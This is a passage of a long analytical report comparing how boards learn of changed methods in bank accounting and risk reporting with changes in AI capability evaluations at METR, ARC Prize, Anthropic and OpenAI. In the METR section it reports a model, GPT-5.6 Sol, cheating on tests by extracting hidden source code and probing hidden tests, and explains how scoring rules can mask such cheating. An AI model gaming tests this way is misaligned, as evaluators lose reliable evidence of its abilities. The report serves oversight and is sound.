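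The main gap comes from treating a change of estimate differently from a change of principle. Suppose a company buys equipment for $1 billion and expects it to last five years, which makes the annual cost $200 million. After two years, $600 million remains. If managers now expect the equipment to last another six years instead of three, the annual cost falls to $100 million and annual profit before tax rises by $100 million. ASC 250 treats this as a change of estimate, so the company applies it from then on and does not restate earlier years. The company must disclose a material effect on profit, but it doesn't need a letter from its auditor, and AS 2820 does not require the auditor to mention the change in the audit report.

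This lighter treatment makes sense because companies revise estimates constantly as they learn more, and restating earlier years with later knowledge would make the accounts depend on hindsight. But estimates give managers as much room to improve a reported result as principles do. Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about how long depositors would stay was an estimate, like the remaining life of the equipment. When a company changes a method and an estimate together, the two might be hard to separate. ASC 250 then treats the whole change as a change of estimate, though the company must still show that the new method is preferable.

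A board's audit committee gets better protection than investors do when assumptions change. AS 1301, another of the oversight board's standards, governs what an auditor tells the audit committee. Before issuing the audit report, the auditor must make sure the committee learns of any significant change in the process or main assumptions behind a critical accounting estimate, management's reasons for the change and its effect on the accounts. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to providing what the directors of the three banks lacked, because part of the board learns of the change, the reason for it and the size of its effect.

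Under these standards, auditors' duty to tell the audit committee about a change of method does not extend to risk figures. Companies publish value-at-risk outside the audited financial statements, and a bank's internal limits don't appear in the accounts. The standards did not require JPMorgan's auditors to tell the audit committee that a new risk model had halved the reported risk of a trading portfolio. Even when a change affects the accounts, directors may not hear of it until the year is almost over and they have made the year's main decisions.

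### Delaware law and the misled director

In company law, the relevant rule is the directors' duty of oversight. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set out this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million to settle allegations that included illegal payments to doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent such conduct. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement of their suit and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate.

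He also wrote that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the bad faith needed to hold directors liable, and he called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it, for instance by disregarding serious warnings. In either case, they must have known they were not doing their duty.

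Two later cases illustrate such a failure. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure for managers to bring such reports to directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It treated food safety as central to a company that made only ice cream, and held that managers' compliance work could not substitute for a system at board level.

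The Boeing decision of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and relied on whatever managers chose to report. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a problem for the company's reputation instead of investigating the aircraft. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to go ahead on both grounds. Both cases settled, Blue Bell for $60 million and Boeing for $237.5 million. Both rulings came before any trial, and the courts assumed that the allegations were true in order to decide whether the cases could continue.

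A board that receives misleading figures is in a very different position. Its directors may have a reporting system, with a risk committee, monthly reports and limits that trigger warnings. When staff change the method, the reports still arrive on time but no longer include the warning that would have required a response, so the directors do not know about the breach and are not consciously ignoring it.

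Delaware law also protects directors in other ways. Under section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law, they may rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and experts about matters they reasonably believe are within those people's competence. Most companies' charters also free directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. It would therefore not be enough for a shareholder to show that an attentive director would have asked about the method. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery was also reluctant to use the Caremark duty to judge how directors had handled business risk, as opposed to illegal conduct. A limit on trading losses is mostly a matter of business risk, unless breaching it also breaks a rule.

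These protections are sensible because directors work part-time and cannot repeat every calculation, and few capable people would serve if an employee's hidden error could ruin them. But the law gives directors little reason to ask how staff produced a figure. Minutes that record a risk report and a discussion help to defend a board in court, even if no one asked whether the figure was comparable with last quarter's.

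If directors learn that managers plan to end a breach by changing an assumption, and approve the change without asking for evidence, a court could treat the breach and the plan as warnings that they ignored. If the FDIC's account of what Silicon Valley Bank's Risk Committee saw in January 2022 is accurate, those directors were closer to this position than to that of a misled board. Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, and a consultant's study supporting the new assumption would make that difficult.

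Under Delaware law, the people who kept a change from the board may be easier to hold liable than the board itself. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, which includes passing serious warnings upwards. On that reasoning, a chief risk officer who knows that a breach has ended only because the method changed should tell the directors. But liability again depends on bad faith, and an officer who sincerely believes that the new method is better may see nothing to report.

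## METR and ARC Prize: how far a scoring rule moves an AI result

When a company changes an accounting principle, US rules let investors see its profit under both the old principle and the new one. METR and ARC Prize, two nonprofits that test AI models, have published similar comparisons of their own methods. Each has tested the same AI model in more than one way, so readers can see how much of a result comes from the method. A different rule for scoring cheating can multiply one of METR's figures by more than twenty, a larger change than JPMorgan's new risk model made in 2012, when it halved a reported figure.

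### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person would need, so it describes the task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how staff produce the figure. They start with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time paid specialists attempting them. For tasks without reliable times, they often use an expert's estimate. They then choose a harness by trying it out on a small separate set of tasks. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and budget they use to run the AI model. The AI model attempts each task in the main set about six times, and each attempt passes or fails. Software and human reviewers look for cheating by the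 AI model, and the human reviewers correct the scores.

A formula then combines the results. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the time horizon, METR assumes that the AI model's chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

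The method can change at any of these steps, and even the choice of a 50% success threshold affects the result. The same attempts give Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that Anthropic released in February 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over an hour at 80%.

### New tasks in January 2026

In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests.

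Unlike a bank's portfolio, which changes from day to day, an AI model stays the same unless its developer alters it, so if two tests of it give different results, the difference comes from the method or from chance. METR tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the old and new tasks with the old and new software, in every combination. The table gives o3's time horizon in minutes for each one.

| | Old software | New software |
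|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software lowered the figure by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 minutes with the new software. Chance accounts for some of these differences, since the 95% confidence interval around the original 94 minutes runs from 49 to 171. But the comparison supports METR's view that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes in its results.

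METR recalculated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured. It left out some that were no longer available and others that had been far behind the leaders when they came out. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of the much older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Progress therefore looked faster. Time horizons since 2024 had doubled every 109 days under the old method, or about a tenfold increase per year, and every 89 days under the new one, or about seventeenfold.

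METR attributes the faster trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the change, says the most relevant news for people who follow AI was that METR now estimated much faster progress. The new estimate may well be better, but the AI models had not improved between the two calculations.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on large values of β had made the fitted curves too flat. For the strongest AI models, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so METR had overestimated their time horizons. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in a note later that month.

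The same note tries out other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6:

| Method | Time horizon in hours |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 |
| One value of β for all AI models | about 8.4 |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 |
| Public tasks left out and human times adjusted | 5.3 |

An analyst could defend any of these choices. Using one value of β for all AI models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's own method did. Leaving out the public tasks guards against an AI model having been trained on them, although Anthropic told METR that it had not done so. The adjustment for errors in the human times is the least certain, because nobody knows how large those errors are.

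METR also tested what would happen if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results were strictly better, which few directors would expect. The drop occurs because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks, so removing those failures moves it back.

These choices matter most for the strongest AI models. METR's collection contains no task longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already complete some of the hardest ones, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the model's upper limit. The figures are therefore least reliable for the models whose release decisions need the most care.

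### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

METR normally counts an attempt in which the AI model cheats as a failure, but it could also discard the attempt or count it as a success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeding honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% (three out of six) if it discards those attempts, and 70% if it counts cheating as success.

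For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three rules gave very different time horizons. The last column compares them with an invented capability threshold of 40 hours.

| Attempts with cheating | Time horizon | Threshold of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | Not crossed |
| Discard | 71 hours | Crossed |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Crossed |

The AI model and its attempts are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the reported figure crosses the threshold. A developer that switched from discarding these attempts to counting them as failures could report a fall from 71 hours to 11.3 hours without changing the model.

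METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 95% interval around 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, so even the lowest estimate doesn't clearly rule out a 40-hour threshold. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a developer with a 40-hour threshold would need a different test to find out whether its AI model had crossed it.

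An AI model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the work, which is a good reason to count cheating as failure. But the model may still be able to do the work without cheating, and this rule can make it look less capable the more it cheats, which is a problem when the test is meant to detect a dangerous ability. Counting cheating as success can overstate what the model can do, since finding a bug in one test may be weak evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure. A developer could reasonably choose either rule, but it should choose before seeing whether the result crosses the threshold.

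To judge GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and further test scores from OpenAI. This evidence suggested that the AI model was not far ahead of its competitors, and METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's figures about its own model.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Changing the harness can have an equally large effect. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. On 3 September 2026, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features the developer designed for the model.

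The best-known results are 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. They also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the AI model works through a problem before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
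| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness adds 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The higher scores cost less to produce, at $17,332 against $26,098 for maximum effort, so a larger budget does not explain them.

OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed any level after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but its objection to the Standard harness was reasonable if customers would use the model with those features on.

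When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised the 99.9% score. News outlets compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over 7.8%. The rest of the apparent gain came from changing the harness and the effort setting.

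ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them clearly, because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the Provider Adapter shows what an AI model can do with its own developer's tools. In a safety evaluation, a score from a weak harness can underestimate what users will be able to do after release. But a developer that switches to a stronger harness should still run the old one alongside it.

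Mistakes in the questions can also distort a score. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose hardest group is called Tier 4. In June 2026 it published a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. An AI model that solves 30 Tier 4 problems would score 60% out of 50 but about 70% out of 43. OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, which may not be comparable with older scores if they came from a different version.

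An evaluator that has kept the AI models' answers can regrade them if only the answer key is wrong. If the wording of a problem changes, the evaluator has to run the models again, and some may no longer be available.

### What readers could check

METR's January announcement contains most of what a board would need to understand a method change. It lists how many tasks METR added, removed and revised, and shows the old and new time horizons side by side with their confidence intervals. METR explains why it didn't recalculate results for every AI model, and it published the data and code for its analysis. Its public log gives the date of the March correction but not the size of the effect, which readers had to find in the separate note.

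*How to game the METR plot*, an outside analysis, counted the tasks in METR's published data and found only 14 that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading AI models had improved during 2025. A few tasks could therefore strongly affect the apparent rate of progress. Readers can also fit a different curve to the published results, but they can't repeat the whole test because METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that developers can't train AI models on them.

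Even careful disclosure didn't prevent misunderstanding. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the main authors on its original research wrote that many people overstated the precision of time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which readers could see by moving the cursor over the model's dot on METR's chart. A director who received only a printed chart would have missed the interval.

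METR's method has continued to change. In September 2026, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required AI models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Such tasks test abilities that the earlier ones missed, but scoring them depends on human judgement, so a change of judges can also change the method.

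### What developers' reports leave out

AI developers publish their own evaluation results when they release AI models, often with much less detail. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting these evaluations, starting with those for chemical and biological dangers. Under STREAM, a developer should explain what danger a test is relevant to, how it built and scored the test, and how it ran the AI model. It should also report how people performed for comparison and how the results led to its conclusion. A reader could spot many changes of method by comparing two successive reports that include this information.

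Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a more basic criticism the same year. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually did not explain why their results showed that a model was safe, even when it had scored highly on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer may have good evidence that it hasn't published, but unless it states what score would have changed its conclusion, readers can't tell whether it has moved the threshold.

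Developers have reasons to withhold detail. Published test questions can end up in training data, and details of a biological test might help someone cause harm. Anthropic gave a commercial reason in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

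METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Readers can't check that share because the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows where readers are relying on METR's judgement.

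OpenAI had more control over the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a confidentiality agreement, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

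The commercial reason for secrecy does not apply to a developer's own directors, who have a duty to keep its information confidential. They can see the old and new scores and the scoring rule even when competitors cannot. Some tests may be too dangerous to describe in full in a board paper, but staff can still report that the method changed and how much the result moved.

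## Anthropic: changes to planned evaluations and to the policy behind them

Between September 2023 and July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board must approve every revision of the policy, but since October 2024 staff have not needed the board's approval to change or replace the tests they use to apply it.

### From a test result to a safeguard

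In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired dangerous abilities with safeguards, and Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities were about to outgrow its safeguards.

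In version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), capability thresholds now determined when Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards, and the safety levels described only the safeguards. Staff had to show that an AI model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it, so an inconclusive test led to stronger safeguards.

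The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is a body outside Anthropic that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic introduced it in 2023 as an independent check on the company, according to Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Obsolete found only four directors on Anthropic's website six months later. The Trust has a right to be consulted on changes to the policy but cannot veto them.

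The table compares what three versions of the policy require.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the policy | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Same | Same |
| Change to a test | Unclear | No board approval | No board approval |
| Evaluation results | Board and Trust hear promptly | Board and Trust get the report before release | Board and Trust get the report promptly after executives approve it |
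| Failures to follow the policy | Quarterly report to board and Trust | Board hears promptly if the risk is material | Board hears promptly if the risk is material, and gets quarterly updates |

Anthropic said in 2024 that the board would no longer approve tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off false alarms, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for directors to approve each one. This is a fair argument against requiring approval, but not against telling the directors about each change.

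### The departures Anthropic reported in 2024

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the policy in its first year. Unlike the banks, it did so without being forced to by a loss or an investigation. Anthropic (2026), the company's running log of changes to the policy, lists four departures and concludes that each posed minimal risk.

One departure was in how Anthropic tested whether an AI model could act autonomously. Version 1.0 named five tasks for this, including building a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal access keys and adding a feature to a web programming library. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, or three of the five. Anthropic used different tests for its most recent evaluations before the review.

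The review does not give results for both sets of tests, so the size of the effect is unknown. With only five tasks, it could have been large. A model that passed two would score 40%, below the threshold. If staff replaced one of the three tasks it failed with one it could pass, it would score 60% and cross the threshold.

Whether this change needed the board's approval depends on how one reads version 1.0. Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders and expected them to change substantially, which suggests that staff were free to replace them. But it also gave slight changes to the set of evaluations as an example of a policy update, and updates required board approval. Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity and argued that the new tests better measured the intended ability, which was to complete tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That may well be right, but directors who had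 approved the original five tasks would still have needed to know that the result came from different tests.

Anthropic also finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. A delay this short is unlikely to have hidden much. Anthropic used the time to improve its elicitation, the methods that draw out what an AI model can do, which tends to raise scores. In response to the delay, version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months, and this change mattered more than the delay itself. Anthropic reasoned that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of testing well. But the longer interval also gives new tools and further training more time to improve a model before anyone tests it fully.

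Weak elicitation was a more serious problem. Some evaluations did not use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an AI model to reason step by step, or best-of-N, which takes several answers and keeps the best. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If it makes ten attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success is

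1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A test with one attempt would give 20%. Anthropic considered a substantial underestimate unlikely and had disclosed the weaknesses in an internal report.

The remaining departure concerned a safety margin. Version 1.0 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in technique. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level. If the real margin were only threefold, the model could pass that level between tests. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold margin and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Version 2.0 dropped the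 figure because the science was not mature enough to support it.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave a shorter public account that left out the safety margin and described the replacement of the autonomy tests as a lack of clarity about how and where to note such changes. It also said that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned of three of the four departures and had little reason to think that one of them might have needed a board decision.

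Under version 1.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report any deficiencies to the board and the Trust every quarter. If the officer did so, the directors knew of these problems before the public did. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions what the quarterly reports contained. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better, so some of the departures may have gone unnoticed until the review.

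### The revisions before Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first AI model with level 3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. This followed the rule that an inconclusive result should lead to stronger protection.

Days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had changed what level 3 security had to achieve. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the model against theft by a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said these people were more likely to bypass the model's safeguards than to steal it, and that few employees were capable of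 theft. But a single employee who stole the model and published it could give everyone an unguarded copy.

This revision changed the standard that Anthropic's security had to meet but left the way of measuring it unchanged. It could have turned a failure into a pass, as JPMorgan's decision to raise its risk limit during a breach did. It is not known whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard. The directors needed that information to judge the change, and no public record shows whether they had it. The policy required them to approve the revision, and the new wording and the reasons for it were public before Opus 4 came out.

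A larger dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. The tests were to cover the dangerous abilities and include "warning sign" evaluations, which would detect a model getting close to those abilities. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained no such tests, although Anthropic said it had ruled out the model needing level 4 safeguards.

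Obsolete accused Anthropic of quietly abandoning the commitment. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the warning-sign evaluations were still missing.

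The published versions partly support both sides. The spokesperson cited the October 2024 revision, whose change log did not mention dropping the promise. But in the change log for version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, Anthropic stated plainly that it had decided not to keep the promise. It explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the commitment would add needless complexity. The summary of the same revision on Anthropic's website mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards.

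Anthropic disclosed the change about two months before the release, but in a place where few people outside the company would look. Obsolete corrected its article to acknowledge that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed it. Directors who read the text they were approving would have seen the change, though they may not have known that a level 3 model was so close.

Losing the promise still matters because the promise required Anthropic to choose its tests before it had results that could influence the choice. Readers of the policy could not tell what result would have led Anthropic to conclude that Opus 4 needed level 4 safeguards.

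### Version 3.0 and the Trust's new powers

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which it presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

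Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore now promises to delay development only in certain situations, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It says it may also pause in other cases.

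Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The earlier texts support this, although version 1.0 allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. But many people had understood the policy differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not keep, but raised the concern that other developers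 would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The rewrite also changed when the directors receive information. Under version 2.0, they got a report on a model's abilities before its release. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its AI models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then promptly send it to the board and the Trust. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks, but the policy does not require the directors to see that analysis before the release.

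The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that it adds little to the risk its competitors already create. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report, which gives the Trust a veto when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly on matters including capability evaluations.

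Each Risk Report must describe noteworthy changes to safeguards and to the company's safety goals since the previous report. The required contents do not include changes to evaluation methods. Directors will see the evaluations and their results, and regular briefings may cover what has changed, but nobody has to give them the result the old method would have produced.

The policy required the board to approve version 3.0 and to consult the Trust. The public does not know what the Trust advised, whether any director objected, or whether staff compared what the old and new policies would have required for the models then in use.

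### Automated AI research: from set tasks to judgement

One of the thresholds is for AI models that can take over AI research, which could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. In version 2.0, a model could cross it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by speeding up progress so much that one year brought two years' worth at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate as a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, so two years' worth would be 35², or roughly a thousandfold. Version 2.1 split the two criteria into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

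At first, staff could rule out both abilities without measuring them directly, by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This test is fairly objective, and a model that fails it is far from replacing a researcher. But the test stops being useful once models can do the tasks, because passing it does not establish whether a model could replace a researcher.

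By early 2026, the evidence depended much more on judgement. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its developers' work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

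The announcement candidly disclosed that the basis for the conclusion had changed. A director who saw only "not crossed" for each successive model would have missed the change. But the announcement did not specify what finding would have reversed the conclusion. The policy in force that day still required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not show otherwise, so it was important to know how much doubt would trigger that requirement.

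Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that policy, and Anthropic has since revised the definition of the threshold twice. In April it specified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 9², or 81-fold. If researchers instead become twice as productive, and this doubles only the rate at which efficiency improves, efficiency rises ninefold and computing power still threefold, for a total of 27-fold. That is one and a half times the normal rate of progress, so the threshold is not crossed.

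Anthropic said on its website that this revision did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. It said much the same in the policy's change log, but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect the original intent.

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, AI capabilities might normally improve by 10 points a year. If other sources of progress slowed to 5 points and AI tools brought the total back to 10, AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the overall pace would be unchanged. Under version 3.4, this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that in such a case the slowdown elsewhere might continue to offset the gains from AI. That is a sensible reading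 of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could account for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

The threshold in version 3.4 is also harder to meet in other ways. AI models would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, whereas automating the work of an entry-level researcher used to be enough. A doubling of progress would still meet the threshold too, but Anthropic now compares it with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, instead of an average. A separate threshold covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, so the policy still addresses the dangers that AI R&D-4 was meant to catch.

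Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that a model was below the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic determines that a model has crossed it, so an inconclusive assessment no longer automatically leads to stronger safeguards. Some of the promises to delay development also depend on this determination, as does the requirement to send a heavily redacted Risk Report to an outside reviewer.

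In November 2026, METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up in a year, and its range included values below and above a doubling, so much depends on these definitions. The policy also calls for a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI, but Anthropic's researchers were already using AI a year earlier. A different starting point could put the company above or below the threshold, and the policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer choose it.

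## OpenAI: what the board was told about safety review

The dispute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is about a review that an internal safety body was supposed to carry out before releases, rather than a changed calculation, scenario or test, as at the banks and Anthropic. Former insiders say that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, once skipped this review, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrongly claimed on another occasion that a new AI model didn't need it. A former director says Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but the directors who took over after she left reject her account.

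Directors rely on a safety approval much as they rely on a risk figure. They don't repeat the review, and they assume that a released model has passed it. If someone skips the review for one release, the papers directors receive may look no different.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee, to review AI systems before release. It was not a board of directors; OpenAI's directors sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company.

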